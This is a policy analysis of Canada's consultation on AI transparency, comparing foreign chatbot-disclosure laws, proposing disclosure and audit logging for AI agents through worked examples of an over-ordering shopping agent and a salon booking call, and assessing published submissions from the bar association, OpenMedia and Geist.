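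The limited additional evidence on cost is mixed. Colorado's legislative staff expected the chatbot law to add only minimal work for state agencies, which could absorb it without new money, but their estimate did not include the cost to companies. The law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) concluded that the draft rules create more operational work than the statutes suggest. Seyfarth sells compliance advice, but the draft supports its conclusion. Besides the display requirements for minors, notices to all users would have to be readable on every device the operator supports, accessible to people with disabilities and available in the languages the operator ordinarily uses. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) promised a revised draft by September 23 and took comments until at least October 26, so some details may change.

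### What a firm in several markets already has to do

Suppose the furniture chain with the unlabelled chatbot, Sam, also sells to customers in France, Maine and Utah. It must ensure that French customers learn by their first interaction that Sam is AI, either as the provider itself or by using a supplier that complies. In Maine, the chain must label Sam if customers could reasonably take the chatbot for a person. In Utah, Sam must answer truthfully when someone clearly asks whether it is AI.

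Placing the sentence "You are chatting with an AI system" above the first message would meet most of these requirements, provided that the chain also gives the notice by text and phone and that Sam never contradicts it. The chain would already have French wording for its customers in France, so extending the notice to Canada would mean switching it on for Canadian visitors and checking the English and French versions. It would already have done the costlier work of finding out where it uses AI.

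A Toronto company with a companion app has more to do, because it needs New York's opening notice and three-hour reminders, California's break reminders for known minors and, from January, Colorado's disclosures and age estimation. It may be cheapest to give every user the New York schedule and add the stricter displays for minors. A Canadian rule requiring an opening notice would then add almost no work, but one with its own reminder interval or definition of a companion would add a good deal more.

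This is the strongest argument for compatibility, and it also weakens the complaint that notices are too burdensome, at least when large companies make it. A business that can label its chatbot for shoppers in France would have trouble explaining why it can't do so in Canada.

The argument is weaker for firms that sell only in Canada. A dealership in Toronto has no European customers, so it hasn't already had to comply abroad. It might still get a notice at little cost if its supplier also sells in the EU, since the supplier has to build the feature for that market. But the supplier can show the notice only to European visitors, and without a Canadian rule the dealership has little reason to ask for it.

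Compatibility with foreign rules doesn't determine how far Canada's own rule should extend, either. A rule limited to companion chatbots would match California's and New York's but leave out most customer service chatbots, while a rule like the EU's would include them. A company that follows the broader rule will usually meet the basic notice requirement in the narrower ones, so a broad Canadian rule would not conflict with American law. But it would also cover many Canadian shops that no foreign rule affects.

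Copying a particular foreign statute is also risky because that statute may change. Colorado repealed a general notice duty before any company had to comply with it. Several laws require a clear statement that the other party is AI and an honest answer to anyone who asks, and these shared duties are the least likely to become outdated. Canada could put both in a statute and leave the details to regulations or guidance.

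## What should be disclosed and recorded when an AI agent acts

Telling customers plainly that they are dealing with AI, and answering honestly if they ask, covers much of what they need to know about a chatbot. It covers much less of what people need to know about an AI agent, which can spend money or send messages while nobody is watching. Someone whose agent made a bad purchase overnight already knows that an AI did it, but wants to know what it did, on what instructions, and who will refund them.

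ISED asked four questions about agents:

- Are people concerned about agents, and where does it matter most to know that one is in use?
- Who should disclose that an agent is in use, what should they record about its activities, and what should they disclose to whom?
- What do businesses need to know to use agents confidently and safely, and can they get this information now?
- Do existing technical tools, market practices and laws provide enough transparency, and if not, what should the government do?

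### Three audiences for one agent

A chatbot's notice is for the person in the conversation, but an agent may deal with several parties that need different information: the person it acts for, the person or business on the other side, and other agents.

Someone who asks an AI agent to book a hotel room needs to know what it may do with their credit card, whether it will ask before paying and how to cancel. ISED notes that users may not know what permissions they have given an agent, when it is acting for them, whether a human remains in control, or how to reverse what it has done. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from a group of UK regulators called the DRCF, points out that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes the transaction harder for the user to follow.

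The hotel needs to know that software is making the booking, whether the software may accept a non-refundable rate, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. It does not need to know the most Priya would pay, which she has good reason to keep private. A rule requiring agents to disclose their full instructions to everyone they deal with would weaken the bargaining position of the people they act for.

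If the hotel also uses an agent, two programs negotiate the booking. The hotel's agent needs a credential it can check automatically, showing who operates Priya's agent and what that agent may agree to. The sentence "I am an AI system" is little use to the hotel's agent.

People most need to know about an AI agent when it can commit someone to a contract, share personal information or do something hard to undo. An agent that sorts its user's own calendar hardly needs a notice. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the government's own work, lists grants, procurement, regulation and decisions affecting people's rights or access to services as high-impact contexts. The risks it identifies in these contexts include reduced transparency and difficulty explaining how an agent produced and used its results.

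### The four measures ISED floats

ISED lists four things that disclosure could cover but does not assign them to anyone. The table gives one workable division.

| Measure | Who would disclose | What they would disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and how agents are used | The deployer | That an agent is acting, and for what purpose | The person or business the agent contacts |
| What actions agents may take | The deployer, with documentation from the developer | Spending limits, accounts the agent can use, what it cannot do | The user before switching it on; the other side only as far as the deal requires |
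| How humans oversee agents | The deployer | Which actions need approval, and how to stop or reverse them | The user |
| Chain of custody between agents | Every company whose agent took part | What its agent did, on whose instructions, and what it passed on | The next company in the chain; the user or an investigator in a dispute |

The first measure could also serve the government, because ISED thinks that seeing how companies use agents could help show how large and how likely the risks are. A regulator would need totals for this, such as the number of purchases agents made in a year and the number that users disputed. A notice to a hotel clerk would not provide these totals, because nobody counts the notices.

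Precision matters more than length when describing an agent's permissions. A user learns much more from "can spend up to $50 a month at this store without asking you" than from "can access your shopping account". A business that buys an agent for its staff needs the same details from its supplier, as well as information on how often the agent fails and access to its logs. According to ISED, specialized firms already sell software that monitors agents and restricts what they can do, and independent services test agents against published security standards. A small firm may not be able to afford either, or know which test to trust.

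Statements about human oversight can mislead even when they are true. A company could truthfully report that a human approves every purchase, even if its agent asks for permission so often that users learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, compares this to attackers who flood people with login requests until someone approves one. Users would learn more from a list of the actions that need approval, and would probably read the requests more carefully if there were fewer of them.

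Chain of custody is the most technical of the four measures. In an example from *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To ask for a refund, the traveller has to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

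### Logs across several companies

Kühlewind and Birkholz, who work at Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, propose that every participant keep its own records and link them with a shared identifier. For the flight, this would work roughly as follows:

1. The traveller's software records the request for a cheap flight and gives the task an identifier.
2. The traveller's agent records what it asked the booking agency's agent to do and within what limits, and passes on the identifier.
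3. The agency's agent does the same when it contacts the airline.
4. The airline records the order as it arrived, without relying on the agency's account of it.
5. If the traveller approves a higher price along the way, the software records the permission before and after the change.

An investigator can then collect and compare every record with that identifier. If the agency's agent received a request for a cheap ticket but ordered business class, the agency is at fault.

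The separate records matter because a company could alter or lose a log that makes it look bad. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an independent service to keep important records, and a public-style register where companies can add entries but not delete them. They acknowledge that their design fails if a company refuses to record what happened or if all the participants collude.

Logging is much easier within a single company. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which human assistants rarely do. For instructions from one agent to another, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording who made the request, the task, the permission the agent used, the time and the outcome.

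Other companies can use these records only if they can interpret them. One supplier may record a purchase as "checkout" and another as "tool call 7". OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is developing common names and formats for records of how agents call models, use tools, make decisions and interact with one another. ISED reports that Anthropic already lets organizations monitor its agent product Claude Cowork this way. A common format lets companies compare logs but doesn't ensure that the logs are accurate. Kühlewind and Birkholz say current methods for tracing a request across the web would also need extra fields for identity, delegation and permissions.

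### Proving which agent it was

A log entry such as "agent 42 bought a ticket" doesn't reliably identify the agent if any program can call itself agent 42. Verifiable identity credentials are meant to prevent this impersonation. The agent's operator or an identity service issues a digitally signed credential, and the agent holds a matching secret key. When the agent contacts a store, the store checks the signature and has the agent prove that it holds the key. The store then checks what the agent is allowed to do and until when, and saves the results of both checks with the order.

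Checking an AI agent's permission is as important as checking its identity. The digital identity consultant Flanagan (2026) explains in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it. A store can also confirm that an agent has permission to buy something without learning who gave that permission.

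Researchers also have to decide what each identifier should refer to. Thousands of people may use copies of the same agent, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each running copy. An agent can also create other agents to do parts of a job, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an identifier could link their actions to the original agent. It also suggests that identifiers could become part of existing duties to tell people they are dealing with AI. For example, a hotel's booking system could turn a verified credential into a label on the clerk's screen.

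### How mature the tools are

Of these tools, logging within one company is the furthest along. Products for it are on sale, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of an agent's actions, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. Some products already use OpenTelemetry, although its conventions for AI are still in development.

Credentials work best where one business controls both the agent and the systems it uses. That business can build on OAuth, a long-established protocol that lets one application act in another without the user's password. Credentials are harder to use with consumer agents, according to NIST, because a store has little control over how a shopper's agent identifies itself and may not be able to tell the agent from the shopper. FIDO, an industry group that develops login standards, is in the early stages of exploring credentials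 that would link agents to their users.

Records that follow a task from one company to another are the least developed. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, for a session on the subject. The IETF declined in July but held one in November, with half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group. The proposal by Kühlewind and Birkholz remains an individual draft with no formal standing.

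A year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether identity and logging schemes for agents would be effective or practical on a large scale. That still seems right for schemes that several companies would have to adopt together.

### Twelve packages instead of one

In ISED's example of an agent error, a consumer tells an agent to reorder a household item every month without asking for confirmation. The agent misinterprets the instruction and orders twelve packages instead of one package of twelve.

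Suppose the item is paper towels at $18 a package. A useful log might contain these entries, invented for illustration:

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 7:02 p.m. | Agent's operator | Instruction from user: "Buy the 12-pack of paper towels every month. No need to ask me." |
| May 3, 7:03 p.m. | Agent's operator | Permission: one order a month from this store, using the saved card. Spending limit: none. |
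| June 3, 8:00:01 a.m. | Agent's operator | Agent read product page. Item 4471: paper towels, package of 12 rolls, $18. Copy of page saved. |
| June 3, 8:00:03 a.m. | Agent's operator | Agent filled in order form. Item 4471, quantity 12. Model version and operator's settings saved. |
| June 3, 8:00:04 a.m. | Store | Order received from agent. Item 4471, quantity 12, total $216. |
| June 3, 8:00:05 a.m. | Store | Card charged $216. |

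The error arose between 8:00:01 and 8:00:03. Item 4471 was already a package of 12, but the agent entered 12 as the quantity. The store's record matches the operator's, so the store received what the agent sent.

Other entries would point to other causes. If the store had received an order for one package and shipped twelve, the store would be at fault. If its page had described item 4471 as a single roll, the agent's order would have been reasonable. If the user had typed only "order 12", the instruction would have been ambiguous. The saved page could also reveal hidden instructions for agents to buy more. ISED warns that malicious actors can trick shopping agents into buying the wrong thing.

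Even this log doesn't fully explain the mistake. The developer's model may have misread the page, or the operator's settings may have caused it to copy any number in the request into the quantity field. Although the model and settings would mean nothing to the user, saving both would let an investigator rerun the order under the same conditions, then change one of them and see whether the error disappears.

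The store's evidence is much weaker if the user gave the agent her password, because the store would have recorded an ordinary purchase by the user herself. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that when an agent logs in as a human, no one can use an audit log to distinguish the agent's actions from the human's.

### Who pays for the other eleven

Finding the error does not decide who pays the $198 for the extra packages. The simplest solution is to return them, if the store agrees, but someone still has to pay for shipping. The store can argue that it delivered what the agent ordered, and the user can argue that her instruction was clear. The operator may reply that she chose to skip confirmation and accepted terms making her responsible for purchases. ISED reports that some businesses consider users responsible when agents don't follow their directions. If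 the model was at fault, the operator may try to recover the money from the developer.

Canada has no law specifically about AI agents. ISED points to consumer protection law, which requires products to be reasonably safe and to perform as advertised, and to civil liability for harm that a company should have foreseen. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer. That chatbot acted for the airline, whereas the paper towel agent acted for the customer, who had authorized it to buy something. Canadian courts have not settled how to treat that difference.

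A good practical reason to make the operator refund the user first is that the operator could have set a default spending limit, or paused an order twelve times larger than the product page suggested. A $30 monthly cap would have prevented the loss without any disclosure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends assigning accountability to roles in advance, such as the system's owner, rather than depending entirely on finding one culprit afterwards. The operator would still need the logs to recover money from the developer or to show that the user had asked for twelve packages.

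### An agent phones a hair salon

ISED's example concerns the person the agent works for, but a phone booking raises the question of what the person who answers should know. Suppose Omar asks an AI assistant to book a haircut. It calls a small salon in Winnipeg, the owner stops work to answer, and the assistant asks in a natural voice for an appointment on Saturday at ten.

The notice would be for the salon owner, who falls outside ISED's three categories. The deployer, here the company that offers the assistant, should have to give it to her, because the company controls the assistant's opening line and can add the notice to every call at once. Omar isn't on the call and may not know exactly when it happens, so a duty on users like him would depend on thousands of people remembering to change a setting. He should still be barred from telling the assistant to impersonate him. The developer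 should make sure the assistant answers honestly if the owner asks whether it is a person.

The notice could be short:

> Hello, I'm an AI system calling for a customer named Omar. I can book an appointment, but I can't agree to a deposit.

The second sentence matters because the salon may charge for missed appointments. If the assistant agrees to a fee that Omar never authorized, the owner could lose the fee and the Saturday slot. She also needs a phone number for Omar in case she has to reschedule.

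Deployers have a reason to leave out the notice, because an owner who dislikes automated calls may hang up. The Chinese truck drivers also responded less often when the caller disclosed that it was a chatbot. But the call takes up the owner's working time, and agents could make many more calls than customers did. If she knows that an AI is calling, she can direct it to her booking page and go back to her client.

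It is less clear who must give the notice if Omar runs the agent himself. ISED notes that open-source platforms such as OpenClaw let almost anyone with an internet connection download and personalize an agent. It also defines deployers as organizations, so a call from Omar's own computer might have no deployer. A rule could treat a person who runs an agent as its deployer for this purpose, though a regulator would rarely find it worthwhile to pursue someone for failing to give notice on a call about a haircut.

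If the salon has an AI receptionist, no human hears the notice, so the two systems could exchange credentials instead. Omar and the owner should both receive written confirmation of the time and any fee.

### Singapore's framework and the EU directive

ISED cites one foreign model that guides companies before they use agents and another that concerns compensation after something goes wrong.

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on January 22, 2026, and the government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first of its kind. Under the framework, organizations should assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and enable users to act responsibly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). Conventus Law's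 *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them.

The framework ties users' responsibility to transparency and training, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. This is fairer than making users responsible through terms of service, because someone who sets a $500 limit after a clear explanation has made a choice, unlike someone who never learned that the agent had no limit.

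The EU's 2024 product liability directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence to a person claiming compensation. Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective. Courts presume a defect only in certain circumstances, such as when a company fails to disclose evidence as required. ISED therefore overstates the directive when it writes that products are presumed defective unless the provider produces evidence to the contrary.

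ISED suggests this duty could encourage companies to document their agents' actions. It might, since a company with good logs can show that its agent worked properly. But the duty applies only to evidence the company has, so some may decide it is safer to keep fewer records. A duty to hand over logs works better if the law also specifies what companies must log.

The directive would not help the buyer of the paper towels in any case, because it covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, so its effect on how they document agents is still unknown. For most mistakes by shopping agents, Canada would learn more from consumer and payment rules.

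### The privacy cost

A log that can settle a dispute can also reveal a lot about the user. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing what they told an agent. Their instructions might mention a price limit, a medical condition and a job interview they are hiding from their employer, and an airline needs almost none of this to sell a ticket.

A shared identifier increases the risk because it can connect a person's dealings with an airline, a pharmacy and a bank. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use leaked activity records to find valuable targets, and could steal the identifiers themselves. Logs may also contain information about people who never chose to use an agent. The record of Omar's booking could include the salon owner's voice and whatever her client said in the background.

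Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to reduce the exposure. An agent could use a different identifier with each service, or a company could replace the names of earlier participants with a code only it can decipher. A chain of custody is meant to trace a task across companies, and both methods make that harder. They suit ordinary browsing better than a purchase that someone may later dispute.

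Companies could also put a hash in the shared record instead of the user's words. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends hashing important inputs so that logs hold less sensitive data. In the paper towel case, a hash made on May 3 could show that the operator had not rewritten the instruction in June. But someone would still have to keep the instruction itself, because nobody can read "the 12-pack" from the hash.

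Records are most useful when agents spend money or enter into contracts, and keeping the details seems acceptable there if operators do so only while a dispute remains possible. A permanent record of every search an agent makes is much harder to justify. Users should be able to see the log without going to court, because otherwise the operator holds the best evidence of its own mistake and the user can't use it.

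### Whether to wait for the standards

ISED leaves open whether the government should act on agents yet. The argument for waiting is strongest for technical requirements. Flanagan wrote in October that new groups and specifications for AI seemed to appear almost weekly (*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, 2026). Flanagan also explains that the proposals for agents under discussion in the OAuth group are at different stages, and that discussion there does not make them standards (*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, 2026). The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) promotes another framework. If Canada required one of these now, the rest of the world could abandon it, and small firms would have to pay for the replacement. A format used only in Canada would also be of little use when the chain of custody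 runs through an American booking agency and a French airline.

Waiting is harder to defend for basic duties. The monitoring products ISED describes are for organizations that run agents, and those organizations have little reason to show a customer the log of an expensive mistake. Technical standards can specify how to write a log entry, but they do not oblige a store or an operator to keep it or share it. Also, if the government waits for evidence of harm before it requires records, it may not get that evidence, because nobody will have kept the records.

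A limited rule would need only existing technology. It could require deployers to identify an agent as AI when it contacts a person, tell users how much it can spend without asking, and give them a record of its purchases on request. An ordinary database could store every entry in the paper towel log. The government could leave credentials and records that span more than one company to the standards bodies, and meanwhile require good logs from suppliers of the agents it buys for its own departments.

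## How businesses, lawyers, academics and campaign groups answered

The respondents who have published their views agree that companies should disclose at least some of their uses of AI. They disagree about which uses, how much disclosure helps by itself, and what kind of law Canada needs.

### Who has answered in public

Few organizations seem to have published their submissions. The Canadian Bar Association's submission came from its privacy and access law section and its intellectual property law section. OpenMedia (2026), which campaigns for an open and affordable internet, sent its comments on the last day and drew partly on its 2025 survey about AI. Geist, who teaches law at the University of Ottawa, made his submission in a personal capacity. None of them runs a large customer-service operation, so ISED will have to learn from others what it costs a telecom company to label its chatbots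 or a small shop to offer a human alternative.

Businesses are best placed to supply those figures, but their answers are hard to find. Neither the Canadian Chamber of Commerce nor BSA, a trade group for business software companies, appears to have published one. On September 1, while the consultation was open, BSA (2026) did file comments on Bill C-36, covering privacy protections and cross-border data transfers. The bill may have seemed more urgent to BSA because it carries large fines, while the discussion paper contains no draft rule. Other companies may have emailed ISED without saying so publicly, or filled in the anonymous survey, whose answers can't be attributed to them.

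Before the consultation opened, several organizations had told the government what they wanted from AI policy. For instance, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada commented on the national AI strategy in a letter dated October 31, 2025 (*OPC Submission to ISED consultation on a renewed AI strategy*). Such documents show where an organization stood at the time, but they are not responses to the questions ISED asked in July 2026.

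Law firms wrote about the consultation for their clients. Miller Thomson (2026) told organizations that they could help shape the government's approach "before it is shaped for them", and that new disclosure obligations and ways of tracking agents could follow. Marks & Clerk's *The Government of Canada opens public consultation on AI transparency* describes the consultation as a possible signal of what the government will expect. These notes show what advisers told businesses to prepare for, which may differ from what the businesses wanted. Miller Thomson was also offering to help clients write submissions, so it had a reason to stress urgency, though it made clear that the government had not committed to legislation.

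### Which conversations need a notice

The bar association's sections and OpenMedia both oppose putting a notice on every use of AI. The sections would require disclosure when AI's involvement materially affects whether people can trust what they see, according to CBA National Magazine. In conversations, they consider clarity most important when someone's rights may be affected, and in medical, financial, legal, employment and public-service settings. Citing disclosure fatigue, OpenMedia wants companies to reserve consumer notices for consequential decisions, uses of personal data, and points where the customer could turn to a human or appeal.

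The lawyers list settings, while OpenMedia lists moments within an exchange. At a bank, the lawyers' approach would most naturally lead to a notice at the start of any chat, because the whole conversation is in a financial setting. Under OpenMedia's approach, the bank could wait until the customer applied for a loan or the chatbot opened their account records. The notice would then appear next to the decision it concerns, but the customer might already have relied on several answers. The pizza-ordering experiments also suggest that people react worse when they learn about a chatbot partway through a conversation.

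Neither group's published summary works through individual cases, so the verdicts below are inferences from their general wording.

| Conversation | Bar association sections | OpenMedia |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's chatbot discusses a mortgage | Notice, because the setting is financial | Notice when the chatbot uses the customer's data or affects the decision |
| A dealership's chatbot offers to buy a car | Notice, if a private sale counts as financial | Notice, because the offer is consequential |
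| A shop's chatbot tracks a parcel | Not a priority setting | Possibly, because the chatbot looks up personal data |
| A companion chatbot talks to a 15-year-old | Notice, with extra protection for a minor | Notice, at least about the use of personal data |
| A museum's chatbot gives opening hours and stores nothing | Not a priority setting | No, unless the museum offers a human alternative |

The parcel example shows how broad OpenMedia's second condition could be. Most useful customer-service chatbots look up an order, an account or an address. If each lookup counts as a data use that requires a notice, the rule would cover nearly all of these chatbots and might cause the fatigue OpenMedia wants to avoid. A regulator could limit the condition to uses customers would not expect, such as keeping a transcript to train a model.

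OpenMedia's third condition would require companies to give notice at points where a human alternative exists, so a company could avoid some notices by offering no human alternative. OpenMedia would close this loophole by also giving people a right to reach a human, so the government should not adopt the notice condition without that right.

People who care mainly about deception have a good reply to both groups. Someone who chats with "Emily" about a late parcel may want to know that Emily is software, even though no money or legal right depends on it. A broad rule would also save small firms some legal work. A florist could follow "label your chatbot" without a lawyer, but under a narrower rule would have to decide whether a refund is a financial matter.

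The bar association's sections may be close to this view. They want Canadians to know when they are interacting with AI, "particularly" in the settings on their list, which allows for notices elsewhere. A rule could require a short notice from every chatbot that customers might take for a human, and a fuller one in the listed settings. That would keep disclosure proportionate, as the sections prefer, and Emily would still need a notice.

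The sections also call for extra protection for minors and vulnerable users. Operators would have to know who those users are to provide it. A chatbot can ask for a date of birth, but children can lie, and more reliable methods, such as checking identity documents, require everyone to hand over more information. Vulnerability is even harder to establish, since someone who has begun to depend on a companion app will not have reported it to the operator. For a plain notice, the simplest approach is to show everyone wording that a 12-year-old can understand. Age checks are easier to justify for restrictions that would be unreasonable to impose on adults.

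### Whether people can act on what they learn

OpenMedia's main criticism is that disclosure helps people make informed decisions only if they have a meaningful choice. It points to Canada's telecom market, one of the most concentrated in the world, and expects AI to develop the same way. ISED suggests transparency can encourage fair competition. But if every phone company in a region answers complaints with a chatbot, a customer who dislikes this can't avoid it by switching companies, however clear the notices are.

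The campaign group OpenMedia wants "mandated personal control" as well as disclosure. Regulation would let Canadians consent or refuse, contest an AI system's decision, and appeal to a human. OpenMedia also asks for consumer-friendly features that auditors can check, because it expects switching services to become increasingly expensive for customers.

Each right would help at a different stage. A phone company's chatbot might refuse to cancel a $240 roaming charge. With only a notice, the customer would know that software had refused. A right to refuse AI would have let her ask for an employee at the start. A right to contest the decision would make the company review the charge. An appeal to a human would help only if that person had the authority to cancel the charge, because an employee who could only repeat the chatbot's answer would just make her wait longer.

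One objection is cost. If a chain's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a month and one customer in ten asks to speak to an employee for ten minutes, the chain needs about 167 more staff hours a month, roughly one full-time job. A large retailer can afford that, but a two-person business that uses a chatbot to answer questions at night cannot put someone on the phone at 2 a.m. It might remove the chatbot, leaving customers without answers until morning.

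The government could reduce the burden by limiting appeals to decisions that cost someone money or deny them a service, and by letting small firms reply the next business day. Quebec already gives people affected by fully automated decisions a chance to present their views to an employee. OpenMedia's proposal would also let people refuse the AI beforehand. Quebec's approach is easier to justify for ordinary customer service, where a quick correction usually serves the customer as well as avoiding the chatbot would.

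A right to consent could also become another notice that people ignore. If every support chat opened with "Do you agree to use AI?", most customers would click yes to get on with their question, as many do with cookie notices. Letting customers type "person" at any time to reach a human would give them more control and interrupt them less.

OpenMedia does not dismiss disclosure, and a notice can be useful without these rights, as it might have been to Giacomelli, the BMW owner. But a customer who knows an answer came from AI can protect herself only if she can check it elsewhere. When the company alone decides whether to refund a charge, customers need a way to challenge the decision.

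The bar association's sections, too, appear to want more than labels. They think Canadians need to know when they are dealing with AI and need clarity about the "acceptable limits" of its use. An employer's notice that AI will screen applicants doesn't settle whether the employer should let the AI reject them without human review. Limits on use would settle that, although lawmakers would have to set them sector by sector.

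### Who should enforce the rules

OpenMedia objects to the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, the regulator that Bill C-36 would create. It argues that the commission would have a serious conflict of interest because it would sit within a ministry whose main interest is promoting investment in AI. OpenMedia also defends the Privacy Commissioner's role in enforcing privacy rights where AI is involved.

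The concern is reasonable, because a fine against a prominent Canadian AI company would be awkward for a minister trying to meet the government's target for AI adoption. Still, a regulator can belong to a minister's portfolio without taking the minister's instructions. The Competition Bureau, for example, is part of ISED but conducts its investigations independently. Its record suggests that a regulator's independence depends on who appoints its commissioners, how easily the government can remove them and who controls their budget, as well as on which ministry it belongs to.

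As an officer of Parliament, the Privacy Commissioner has firmer guarantees of independence than the new body, but weaker powers. Under the current private-sector law, the Commissioner can investigate a company and recommend changes but cannot fine it. Parliament could give the new fining powers to the Commissioner, which would meet OpenMedia's objection to the new body. But not every chatbot notice is a privacy matter. If a chatbot deceives customers by posing as a human salesperson but collects no personal information, the Competition Bureau may be better suited to handle it.

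### Geist's case for making companies publish more

Geist's proposed AI Transparency Act focuses on what AI companies disclose about themselves. Companies would have to publish their safety policies, including when they escalate a concern about a user. They would also have to disclose which works they used to train their models and report each year on government and police demands for user data. Geist believes that a lack of transparency has weakened public trust in AI and that disclosure is the most practical starting point for regulation.

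Geist had been making this case for months. In March, after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, drew attention to how OpenAI handles alarming conversations, Geist (2026) complained that Solomon had needed a meeting with executives to understand the company's safety policies. He wanted companies to disclose the standards they use to decide when to do more than flag content or ban a user. If the government found those standards too strict, he wanted it to help develop uniform ones that better balance safety and privacy. In April, three months before ISED published its discussion paper, Geist (2026) told a Senate committee that Canada needed a transparency act, a proposal his submission develops.

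The duty on training data mostly concerns authors and other rightsholders. The other two could matter a great deal to people who confide in chatbots. Someone who tells a companion chatbot about violent thoughts may know that it is AI but have no idea whether an employee can read the conversation or will call the police. The usual notice doesn't include this. Users could find out from a published escalation policy, particularly if the app linked to it in plain language.

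Publishing the policy also has risks. A person planning an attack could read it and phrase messages to stay below the threshold. Companies could limit this by publishing the general standard, such as a credible threat against an identifiable person, while keeping secret the words and patterns their software looks for. People might also confide less if they knew employees could read their messages. That would be a loss for some lonely users, but hiding the possibility of review from them is a poor way to prevent it.

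AI companies can reply that they already publish a lot. ISED notes that many publish documents on what their models can do and how they manage risks, partly because other jurisdictions require it. California, for example, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess risks and respond to critical safety incidents. A user can read many technical pages of such documents and still not learn when the company would contact police. Annual figures on government demands would also help researchers and journalists compare companies, even if ordinary users never open the reports.

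None of Geist's three duties would have required the dealership to label Quinn, so a government that enacted only those duties would still need a separate rule for customer-service chatbots. Geist does say that transparency should include disclosing where AI is used, and his submission addresses all five of ISED's areas.

Geist also doubts that the bills before Parliament will fill the gaps. He expects Bill C-36 to do little for transparency about automated decisions until at least 2030. He thinks Bill C-34's duty to label synthetic content would not fully deal with material that can mislead people. One reason, which ISED acknowledges, is that the duty would bind social media companies but not those that develop or deploy the AI.

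His timing argument is a strong one against ISED leaving disclosure to the privacy bill, but it also applies to his own proposal. A transparency act introduced in 2027 would have to pass both houses of Parliament, and some of its duties would probably need regulations and a regulator to enforce them, so it might not take effect much before 2030 either. A short act that required only publication could take effect sooner, because companies already have safety policies and would mainly need to release them.

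Academics disagree about whether to regulate chatbots through online safety law. Geist has called Bill C-34 a risky "trust us" bet, and in May he argued before another Senate committee against banning children from using AI chatbots. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Strategy Task Force Final Report*, written at McGill University for the 2025 strategy process, favoured bringing AI platforms under online harms law. It said conversational and agentic systems help some people learn and express themselves but pose significant harms for many others.

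Requiring a company to publish its safety policy does not oblige it to have a good one, so a chatbot that encourages a teenager to withdraw from friends could keep doing so after the policy is published. A duty to reduce harm would address that, but outsiders would have to rely on the regulator's judgment unless companies also had to publish what they did. Supporters of Bill C-34 therefore have a reason to want Geist's disclosures as well, because they would make harm rules easier to check.

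### What respondents want for agents

The Canadian Bar Association's sections gave ISED its most specific published advice on agents. They note that agents can send messages, complete forms and transfer funds, and may need more personal information than someone would volunteer in a single interaction. To book a physiotherapy appointment, for example, an agent might read its user's whole calendar, search their email for a referral and open their insurance account, whereas a receptionist would ask for a name, a phone number and a convenient time.

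The sections recommend a risk-based notice when people interact with an agent and a clear division of responsibility between deployers and platforms. Lawmakers would have to decide what "platform" means, because it is not one of the roles ISED defines. In the case of the twelve packages of paper towels, it could be the company that supplied the agent's software or the online store that accepted the order. A rule that made "the platform" responsible without defining the term would leave the dispute over responsibility unresolved.

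They also call for defined record-retention periods. A minimum period keeps a company from deleting the log before a customer notices a mistake, and a maximum keeps it from holding private information indefinitely. These aims can conflict. A customer in Ontario generally has two years to sue, so a company that deletes everything after 90 days could destroy the evidence for a valid claim. But for most users, the loss of privacy from storing every email an agent read for that long would outweigh the benefit. A company could keep the instruction, the permission and the order for two years and delete the surrounding material much sooner.

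Finally, the sections want businesses to have due-diligence duties. A company might have to read the supplier's documentation, test the agent on a few ordinary tasks and limit its access before connecting it to a bank account. Large companies already do much of this when they buy software, but a bakery that wants an agent to reorder flour probably can't test how it responds to a malicious website. If the law let small firms rely on an independent assessor's certificate, they would not all need to become experts. ISED says the government is developing a Trusted AI Certification program, which might eventually serve this purpose.

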